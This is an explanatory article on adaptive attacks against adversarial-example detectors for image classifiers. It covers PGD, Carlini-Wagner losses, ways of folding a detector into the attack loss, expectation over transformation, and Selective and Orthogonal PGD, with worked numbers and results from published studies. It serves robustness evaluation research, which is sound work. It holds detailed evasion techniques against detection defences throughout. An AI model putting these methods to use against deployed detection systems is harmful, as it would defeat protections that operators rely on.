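# Adaptive attacks on adversarial-example detectors and gradient masking in ensemble defences

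## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An adversarial-example detector is a second test that runs alongside the classifier. It scores each input and rejects it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Many researchers turned to detectors around 2016 and 2017, after repeated attempts to train classifiers that label altered images correctly had failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten early detectors and got past every one. The problem remains open. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of defences that passed tests against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

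### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The classifier's label is the class with the highest value, in this case "cat".

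A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from some desired output. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.13 in the example above and would be 2.3 if the probability of "cat" fell to 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list that gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so attacks that use gradients need little compute.

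Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32×32 pixels. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How small is a small change?

Here x is a clean image with true label y, and x′ is the altered copy. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives x′ a wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* why papers differ in which kind they report. Attack papers tend to use targeted attacks, because an attacker who can force a chosen wrong label can also succeed at an untargeted attack. Defence papers tend to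 report untargeted attacks, since a model that resists them also resists targeted ones. Success rates from the two kinds of paper are therefore not directly comparable.

"Close to x" needs a measure of distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale this to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 under L∞ therefore allows all the red, green and blue values in the image to change at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3% of the range.

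An L2 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal or many pixels a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. A detector can perform well under one measure and far worse under the other. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found this on two of their three datasets when they replaced an L∞ limit of 8/255 with an L2 limit of 3.0.

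Real attackers do not have to respect either limit, since nobody outside a laboratory is confined to changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but defends using such limits, because they are precise enough to make a claim testable and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions. A model that withstands attacks within the limits may still fail under those conditions.

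### Two ways to search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. The attack starts at a random point in the permitted region and repeats the step

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current image, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted region. Under L∞ only the sign of each gradient entry matters: every pixel value moves up or down by α, whichever raises the loss. The projection is then simple clipping. Suppose a value began at 100, the budget is 8 levels and earlier steps have brought it to 107. A further step of 2 would take it to 109, so the attack sets it to 108. For a targeted attack the loss refers to the label t, and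 the step goes downhill.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8, so the attack could get from the clean image to the edge of the allowed region with steps to spare. Vashagh and Razavi-Far still used these settings to make training examples in November 2026, though they ran 80 steps in testing. PGD is trusted partly because of a 2017 experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020 and reported that no single attack strategy would have sufficed for all of them. Gradients can also mislead the search, a condition called gradient masking.

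The second approach looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the search as a sum of two terms:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ its size (squared, in the L2 version) and f a loss on the logits. With Z for the logits and t for the target class,

f(x′) = max( largest other logit − Z_t , −κ )

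In the earlier example, with "dog" as the target, the largest other logit is 5 and the target's is 3, so f equals 2. The attack lowers f until the "dog" logit matches the largest other logit. With κ = 0, f then stays at 0, and the attack can only reduce the size of the change. With κ = 4, the attack continues until "dog" leads by 4, which produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change.

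If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes. If it is too large, the first steps move too quickly towards the target class and the result lies further from x than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still succeeds. They use logits because, with a loss built on probabilities, no single c suits both the start and the end of the optimisation. For such a loss, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the clean image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. The same difficulty arises when the attacker adds a detector's score to the sum.

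### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector is a recent example. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on the same labelling task with adversarial examples mixed in. An image's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold, which is set separately for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of the scores for a batch of clean images. About one clean image in twenty is therefore rejected.

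The share of clean images wrongly rejected is the false positive rate, and the share of adversarial images rightly rejected is the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives this interpretation for the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data. Random scores give an AUC of 50% and perfect scores give 100%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes.

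A detector can have a respectable AUC and still be of little practical use, because the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would choose. On CIFAR-10, with PGD aimed at both the classifier and the verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 79% but caught only 39% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate, and 22% at 1%. Even 5% is a lenient limit, since a service that receives a million clean images a day would reject 50,000 of them. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers in 2017 to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

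Attack papers measure the attacker's success. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) defines SR@N as the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the defender sets the threshold to reject N% of clean images. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the target label and the detector accepts the image. If 97 attempts in 100 produce the target label and the detector rejects 3 of those 97, the success rate is 94%. SR@5 corresponds to a threshold many detector papers use. SR@50 is deliberately extreme, since the defender rejects half of all clean images and an adversarial image gets through only if it scores lower than the median clean one.

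### What detectors measure

Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from. Those that need the least computation take it directly from the classifier's output, such as its highest softmax probability, and catch only adversarial images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Aldahooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, surveyed the more elaborate designs and ran eight of them on four datasets.

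Many detectors use the output of a second network. In the simplest version, the designer trains this network on clean and adversarial images to tell the two apart. Carlini and Wagner describe one variant that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, and another that gives the second network the outputs of the classifier's inner layers instead of the raw image. The verifier above is also a second network, but it learns to identify the object rather than detect the attack.

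Another approach measures density in a classifier's hidden layers. The last layers represent an image as a list of numbers that reflects its content, and clean images of the same class tend to lie near each other in that space. A 2017 detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues estimates how densely training images of the predicted class surround a new image, and rejects the image if the density is too low. Distance-based scores like this are still a standard baseline in 2026.

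Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector that runs the same image through the network many times (30 in Carlini and Wagner's tests), switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. They hoped that a clean image would keep its label whichever parts were off, while the outputs for an adversarial image would vary more. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses a similar idea but changes the image instead of the network. It compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies of it, and treats a large disagreement as a sign of tampering.

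Some detectors examine pixel statistics without using the classifier. An early one by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel breaks an image down into patterns and checks for unusual weight on those along which the training images vary least. It worked on MNIST, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' blank borders, where almost every clean pixel is exactly zero and a typical attack leaves faint traces of grey. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Later detectors use richer statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, and Bryniarski and colleagues evaded one of these as well.

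### Three attackers

How well any of these scores works depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier, which makes the attack static. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the design and weights of both the classifier and the detector, and can compute gradients through both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. The last two kinds of attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence.

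An input made to fool one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. This transferability helps attackers who have limited knowledge of a detector. They can train a substitute, attack it with full access and send the results to the real detector. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by training the defender's model on one half of a training set and the attacker's copy on the other. In 2025, NIST still listed transfer as a working method against systems whose internals are hidden, and said it probably works because different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

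Security claims are judged against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key is public. A defence may keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that, in a credible threat model, the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

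One reasonable objection is that real attackers are rarely so well informed. NIST calls attacks with little or no inside knowledge the most practical kind, and cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. A detector that fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge may still stop people like these. But testing against a fully informed attacker is more informative. If no attacker with full knowledge can get through, less informed ones cannot either, whereas stopping an attacker who has never heard of the detector is almost no evidence that it would stop one who has. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge case only to show that some detectors failed even there. In 2019 they publicly regretted not having said so, and asked others to stop citing their paper in support of zero-knowledge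 evaluation.

This practice continues in *VoteAlign* (November 2026), which describes its attacker as having white-box (full) access, but only to the classifier. The attacks optimise for a wrong label, and the detectors then score the finished images, so the test is zero-knowledge with respect to the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), published a month earlier, uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

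Such an attacker must meet two conditions within the budget. The classifier must mislabel x′ (as t, in a targeted attack), and the detector's score must stay below the threshold. Each condition is easy to meet alone, because a static attack meets the first and nearly every clean image already meets the second. The budget is easy to enforce, because the permitted region has a simple shape and clipping always returns x′ to it. However, both conditions depend on the pixels in complicated, non-linear ways, as Bryniarski and colleagues point out, and clipping cannot restore one condition after a step towards the other has broken it.

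## Fooling the classifier and one detector with a single loss

An attacker who knows the detector can write a single loss for fooling both it and the classifier, then run an ordinary attack on that loss. In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner did this with their existing attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, and wrote a new loss where a detector needed one. The results depended heavily on the loss, and the obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

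### The detector as an extra class

The method is simplest when the detector is itself a neural network. Write Z_1 to Z_N for the classifier's logits over N classes, and D for the detector's single logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−D)), turns D into a probability that the image is adversarial. This probability exceeds one half exactly when D exceeds 0, so the detector rejects images with a positive D. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one function G with N + 1 outputs:

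G_i = Z_i, for each ordinary class i

G_(N+1) = (D + 1) · max_j Z_j, for an extra class, "adversarial"

Suppose the largest class logit is positive. If D is above 0, the factor D + 1 is above 1, so the extra class has a larger logit than every ordinary class. If D is below 0, the factor is below 1, so the extra class has a smaller logit than the top ordinary class. Therefore, if an attack makes G assign an image an ordinary label t, then t has the largest logit in the classifier and the detector accepts the image.

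If three classes have logits 2, 5 and 1 and D = +0.4, the extra class gets a logit of 1.4 × 5 = 7. This is more than 5, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D = −0.3, the extra class gets 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so G labels the image as the second class.

The attacker then puts G into the usual loss, the largest other output minus the target's output, with κ = 0. If the second class is the target, the loss is 7 − 5 = 2 with D = +0.4 and 0 with D = −0.3, where the attack has already succeeded. If the first class is the target, the loss with D = −0.3 is 5 − 2 = 3. The largest other output then belongs to an ordinary class, so only the classifier affects the loss. With D = +0.4 the loss is 7 − 2 = 5, and the attack can reduce the 7 by lowering either D or the second class's logit of 5.

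Carlini and Wagner used G to attack a detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues, which is a separate network trained to tell clean MNIST images from adversarial ones. The attack succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distance from the clean image rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

### When the largest logit is negative

The argument for G holds only if the largest class logit, m, is positive. The extra class wins when (D + 1) · m > m, or D · m > 0. This means D > 0 when m is positive, as intended, but D < 0 when m is negative, so G then reverses the detector's decisions. With logits of −4, −1 and −3 and D = +0.4, the extra class gets −1.4 and loses to −1, so G accepts an image that the detector rejects. With D = −0.3, it gets −0.7 and wins, so G rejects an image that the detector accepts.

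Neither Carlini and Wagner nor He, Wei and colleagues (2017) mention this condition. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues extend G to several detectors and argue that multiplying the largest logit by a factor above one must make it larger. Given the success rates, the failure cannot have been common in the networks of 2017. It is also easy to avoid. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the attacker can add the same constant to all of them before building G. Adding 10 to −4, −1 and −3 gives 6, 9 and 7. With D = +0.4, the extra class then gets 12.6 and wins, as it should.

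The sign can still disrupt the search. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, tried a loss built on G against their own detectors. The search tended to stall, with the largest wrong-class logit flipping between positive and negative while the detectors still clearly rejected the image. This may be because, once the classifier is wrong, their loss is (D + 1) · m − m = D · m. The attack can reduce this product by lowering D or by shrinking m towards zero, and when D is large the gradient favours shrinking m. If m drops below zero, the extra class no longer has the largest logit, even though the detectors still reject the image. Yin and colleagues attacked more effectively by targeting the classifier until its label was wrong and only then the detectors.

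### Why the loss needs a steady scale

Carlini and Wagner chose the product in G because it keeps the function mostly linear, so that one constant c can suit the whole search. The image moves only if c times the slope of the loss outweighs the slope of the distance term. A good c is therefore roughly one divided by the slope of the loss, so a single value can work only if that slope stays about the same.

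In 2016 Carlini and Wagner checked how the classifier's outputs change along a straight line from each of 1,000 clean test images to its adversarial version. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability must therefore follow an S-shaped curve, which explains why a loss built on probabilities is nearly flat near the clean image and steep near the boundary.

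On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, attacks using a loss that compared logits succeeded on every image. Attacks that compared probabilities instead succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values within the valid range. Against an undefended classifier, a better loss fixes this problem, but when a detector is present, the failures caused by a poor loss can look like robustness.

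### Adding a detector term

A plainer alternative to G is to add the two losses. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed a detector that reads an intermediate layer of the classifier, and then attacked it themselves by maximising

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

J_cls is the classifier's cross-entropy on the true label, and J_det is the detector's cross-entropy on the label "adversarial". Raising J_cls makes the classifier mislabel the image, and raising J_det makes the detector label it clean. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

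In practice, the attack combined the signs of the two gradients, not the gradients themselves. Where both signs agree for a pixel value, the value moves by the full step α. Where they disagree and σ = 0.3, it moves by 0.7α − 0.3α = 0.4α in the direction that helps fool the classifier. The size of each gradient doesn't affect the step, so the detector's gradient still contributes its full share even when it is very small.

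Metzen and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of one level in 255. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than chance at separating clean images from successful adversarial ones. They then trained the detector on fresh examples from the same attack, drawing σ at random each time. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, where chance is 50%, but they measured this against only one attack at one small budget. Carlini and Wagner broke a version with ordinary training, so their result does not show how well the hardened one would resist their attack.

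Summing a classifier term and a detector term is still the standard adaptive test. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that computes a statistic comparing possible adversarial images with clean ones. The paper's adaptive attack maximises the classifier's loss minus that statistic, within an L∞ limit. The four attacks in *GraphRectify* combine a classifier term with a term that pushes the detector towards the label "clean". For the classifier term, one uses Carlini and Wagner's logit comparison and the other three use cross-entropy.

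The balance between the terms is easy to get wrong. In the *USAD* formula both have a weight of one, so their relative influence depends on the statistic's units. If a detector's score varies by 0.1 while the cross-entropy varies by 10, the detector will have little effect on the attack. Summing the terms can also cause perturbation waste, in which the attack uses its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met.

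For these reasons, a high detection rate against attacks that use a weighted sum is hard to interpret. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that its detector caught over 98% of such attacks for every σ below 1, after five rounds of training on attacks against itself. The detector may be robust, or the weighted sum may produce weak attacks on it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that readers do not mistake a weak attack for a robust detector.

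### Two stages against a density detector

Some detectors have no logit to put into G. The kernel density detector of Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, works with distances in the classifier's last hidden layer. Write h(x) for that layer's output on image x, and X_t for the training images of the predicted class t. Up to a constant factor, the density is the average over all s in X_t of

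exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / b² )

where b is a bandwidth that sets how quickly a training image's influence fades. A training image at distance b contributes e^(−1), or about 0.37. One at distance 3b contributes e^(−9), or about 0.0001. The detector rejects x if the average, KDE(x), is below a threshold.

The raw density varies over several orders of magnitude, so it would make a poor loss. Carlini and Wagner used its logarithm, which turns those two contributions into 1 and 9, and added a second term to the attack:

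minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) )

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − M, 0 )

Here ℓ is the usual loss on the logits, and M is the median of −log KDE over the training images. If M is 4 and the altered image scores 9, the penalty is 5. The penalty falls to zero and stops affecting the search once the image lies in a denser region than half of the training images.

The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example without using the detector, which typically catches that example. It then starts from that image and minimises the full expression until the detector accepts the result. The two stages can use different values of c. To save computation, Carlini and Wagner at first estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images, less than 5% of the total.

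The attack worked on MNIST, but the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest increase for any detector on that dataset. At this distance people can begin to notice the changes. The attack also succeeded at the same distance without the defender's data, when the defender built the detector from 95% of the training images and the attacker used only the other 5%.

On CIFAR-10, no adaptive attack was necessary. Carlini and Wagner's static attack produced images with a higher density than the clean originals 80% of the time, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92% of images after a Carlini-Wagner attack. The difference probably comes from the version of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used one that limits the number of altered pixels, and it moved CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 distance itself and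 needed only 0.169 on an undefended classifier. The detector may have picked up the larger changes.

### The dropout detector and a loss that failed

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The vector F_r(x) contains the class probabilities from one random run. The uncertainty U(x) is the average squared length of these vectors minus the squared length of their average. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average squared length is 1 and the average vector, (0.5, 0.5), has squared length 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector rejects images with U above a threshold τ.

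This was the strongest of the ten detectors against a static attack, catching 75% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. For the adaptive attack, they modified G in the natural way, giving the extra class the value (1 + U − τ) · max_j Z_j. The extra class again has the largest value exactly when the detector rejects the input, provided that max_j Z_j is positive. The attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images.

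The loss is logically sound but badly scaled. U depends on the probabilities rather than the logits, so it brings back the flat and steep regions that G was meant to avoid, and no single value of c works. An evaluator who stopped here would have concluded that the detector withstands most attacks from an attacker with full knowledge of it.

Carlini and Wagner dropped U from the loss altogether. They sampled K copies of the network, each with one fixed choice of which parts to switch off, and gave each copy its own logits Z_j. The new loss is the sum of the ordinary ones:

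ℓ′(x′) = ℓ_(Z_1)(x′) + … + ℓ_(Z_K)(x′)

If all K copies assign the target label and K is large, nearly any further random draw will assign it too. The outputs then vary little and U is small. Agreement on the label does not guarantee a small U, since the probabilities could still differ between runs, but in practice it was enough for the attack to succeed 98% of the time. Averaging a loss over random draws later became a general technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

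The successful attack had to change the images more. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 1.1 changes each colour value by about 5 levels in 255, which people still cannot see. An image that fools nearly every random version of a network has to transfer between models, and such images lie further from the original. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial images also fooled a network trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. Two years later, Yin and colleagues treated 3.68 and 1.1 as the best earlier results and reported 5.65 and 1.5 for their own detectors.

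### Ten detectors, two kinds of failure

The table gives the study's results for a static attack and for an adaptive attack with full knowledge. False alarms are clean images wrongly rejected. Distances are mean L2 distances, first without the detector and then with it.

| Detector | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% (MNIST); 70% with 40% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 to 2.26 (MNIST) |
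| Second network on the image | 98% accuracy (MNIST); same failure on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 2.31 (MNIST) |
| Second network on inner layers | Catches 81% with 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 to 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST; no difference to detect on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| Classifier limited to the main principal components | No result | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network (MNIST) |
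| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage catches 62% with 37% false alarms (MNIST) | No result |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Misses 100 images (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | No result |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 to 3.68 (MNIST); up to 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring the image before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase |

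Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against the static attack. Several of the original papers had used weaker attacks that make larger changes to the images. For example, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, presents a statistical test of whether a whole set of images comes from the same distribution as clean ones, and reports that 50 adversarial images are usually enough to tell. Carlini and Wagner's attack makes smaller changes, and the test could not distinguish the entire CIFAR-10 test set from its adversarial copy.

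The detector on hidden layers did no better. It runs a series of checks and rejects an image that fails any one of them, so false alarms accumulate. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The weak static result for Metzen and colleagues' detector is less conclusive, because Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train and may not have reached its best performance. Their copy did catch 99% of adversarial images from two older attacks.

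The static attack had not defeated the extra class, the second network on the image or the kernel density detector on MNIST, nor the dropout detector on either dataset, so the adaptive attack is the decisive evidence against them. Grosse and colleagues' extra class caught nearly every static attack, yet an attack on the retrained network succeeded on every image with an L2 distance only 10% larger. For scale, turning four MNIST pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of 2. Metzen and colleagues' detector forced a larger relative increase, 34%, but from a very small starting distance. A distance of 0.227 on CIFAR-10 amounts to changing each colour value by about one level in 255.

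Knowing the detector's exact weights made little difference. Carlini and Wagner attacked a substitute for the extra-class network that was trained on separate data, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the real network. The mean distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer between undefended networks.

Two defences can be broken without a new loss. The first blurs the image by averaging each 3×3 block of pixels. This is the same operation as one more convolutional layer, so the attacker can treat the blur as part of the classifier and attack the longer network. The second is the image-component detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, which can be defeated by restricting which changes the attack makes.

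The blank borders of MNIST digits gave that detector an exaggerated signal. The detector divides an image's weight on each principal component by the typical spread for that component, then measures the variance of the results for the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components lie almost entirely on the border and account for less than 10^(−30) of the variation in the training images. Dividing by such a small spread turns even a tiny change there into a huge number. Images from a simple one-step attack scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean images.

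Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an adaptive attack. They required the variance to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, and enforced this with logarithmic penalties that grow without limit at the edges of that range. The search produced no adversarial MNIST digit and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which they took as a sign that evasion is difficult. But on MNIST, almost any step that changes pixels at the image's border leaves the permitted range. The logarithm is undefined there, so the penalty cannot guide the search back. Carlini and Wagner instead let the attack change only the leading components, so the last ones, and therefore the detector's score, stay the same as in the clean image.

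## Optimising one condition at a time

An attacker could evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector by avoiding the changes it measured, but this works on few other detectors. An attacker can still work on the two conditions separately, choosing one at each step. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues turned this idea into two general attacks, Selective PGD and Orthogonal PGD, and used them to defeat four previously unbroken detectors.

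### What goes wrong with a weighted sum

The usual adaptive attack keeps the image within the budget and minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

L is the classifier's loss for the target label t, and g is the detector's score minus its threshold, so the detector accepts x′ when g is negative. The weight λ sets how much the attack prioritises evading the detector. If λ is too small, the attack finds images that fool the classifier but are detected. If λ is too large, the images evade the detector but are still classified correctly.

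The attacker doesn't know in advance which values of λ will work, and the range can be narrow, as it is for the honeypot detector by Shawn Shan and colleagues. During training, the defender teaches the classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever an image contains a planted pattern. Attacks can then reach that label easily, and the images they produce tend to activate the network in the same way as the pattern. The defender records the average activations the pattern causes, called its signature, and rejects any image whose activations point in nearly the same direction.

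Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an early version of the defence with a weighted sum and tuned λ by hand. A value of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 cut the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success. They reported an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which had a budget 6.3 times larger. Carlini could not explain why the two attempts gave such different results.

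The best weight can also change during a single search. Neural networks are not convex, so a weight that suits the final image may be wrong for the first steps, and in the worst case no fixed weight works throughout. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the relation between the two goals can change. Part of their detector reconstructs the classifier's inner layers from its last one and gives a high score when the reconstruction is poor. They used cosine similarity to compare the gradient for fooling the classifier with the gradient for lowering this score. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

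On clean CIFAR-10 images the median cosine was −0.03, so the two goals hardly interfered. On 1,000 images that a static PGD attack had already pushed to a wrong label, the median was −0.76 and 99.8% of the cosines were negative. The two goals therefore barely conflict at the start of an attack on this detector, but conflict strongly later.

Even a well-chosen weight allows perturbation waste. Suppose the detector's g has fallen to −3, while the "cat" logit is still 1 higher than the logit for the target, "dog". The detector would have accepted the image at −0.1, so lowering g further wasted part of the perturbation budget. With λ = 1, lowering g again, from −3 to −5, would still reduce the weighted sum as much as lowering the classifier's loss by 2. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the kernel density detector had limited this waste on the detector's side, since its penalty dropped to zero once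 the density was high enough.

### When one gradient drowns the other

A weighted sum can also fail because its terms have gradients of very different sizes. Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so where the two gradients have opposite signs for a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel changes. If the classifier's gradient is −0.01 and the detector's is +0.5, the sum is +0.49 and the classifier's term has no effect. Metzen and colleagues had avoided this by taking the sign of each gradient before adding them.

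Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Imbalanced Gradients* and studied it in classifiers without detectors. A common attack loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true class's logit, and either term can dominate the gradient. In their example, the input is a single number that starts at 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 2 in either direction. The label changes only near −2. But at 0 the true-class term is steeper and pulls towards +2, so the attack ends there, where the label is still correct. Following the wrong-class term alone would have led to −2.

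The same thing happened in real networks. On four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, PGD succeeded more often when it raised only the largest wrong-class logit than when it used the full loss. On a classifier with ordinary adversarial training, where the imbalance was small, the full loss did better. Ma and colleagues therefore designed an attack that follows one term alone for the first part of the search and then the full loss, switching the initial term between restarts. Of the 17 defences they examined, six lost more than 2 percentage points of measured robustness compared with the best existing single attack. The correction is modest, but both terms came from one classifier's loss. A classifier and a detector are separate functions with unrelated scales, so there is more room for imbalance.

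### Selective PGD

Selective PGD removes the weight. At each step it checks the classifier's label and follows one gradient:

x_next = Π( x′ − α · ∇L ), if the label is not yet t

x_next = Π( x′ − α · ∇g ), if the label is t

The search begins at a clean image, which the detector normally accepts, so the first steps work only on changing the label. By the time the label is t, the detector will often reject the image. The attack then lowers the detector's score until the label is no longer t, returns to the classifier, and keeps alternating between the two. Because the attack never adds their gradients, a large detector gradient cannot outweigh the classifier's.

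The rule doesn't check whether the detector has already accepted the image, so the attack keeps lowering g after both conditions hold. This does no harm as long as the label stays at t, and it helps if the defender later chooses a stricter threshold. The image may cross the classifier's boundary many times, so a sensible attacker saves every image that meets both conditions instead of relying on the last one.

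The weakness is that successive steps can cancel. If the classifier's and detector's gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step that moves the input toward the attacker's intended label also raises the detector's score, and the next step, which lowers that score, undoes most of that progress.

### Orthogonal PGD

Orthogonal PGD makes the same choice at each step, but first removes the part of the step that would disturb the other condition. Write a for the gradient the attack wants to follow and b for the gradient it wants to leave undisturbed. The direction it uses is

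d = a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b

where a · b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The subtracted term is the projection of a onto b, or the part of a that lies along b. What remains is perpendicular to b.

Take an image with only two pixel values, a classifier gradient a = (1, 0) and a detector gradient b = (−0.8, 0.6). Then a · b = −0.8 and b · b = 1, so

d = (1, 0) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

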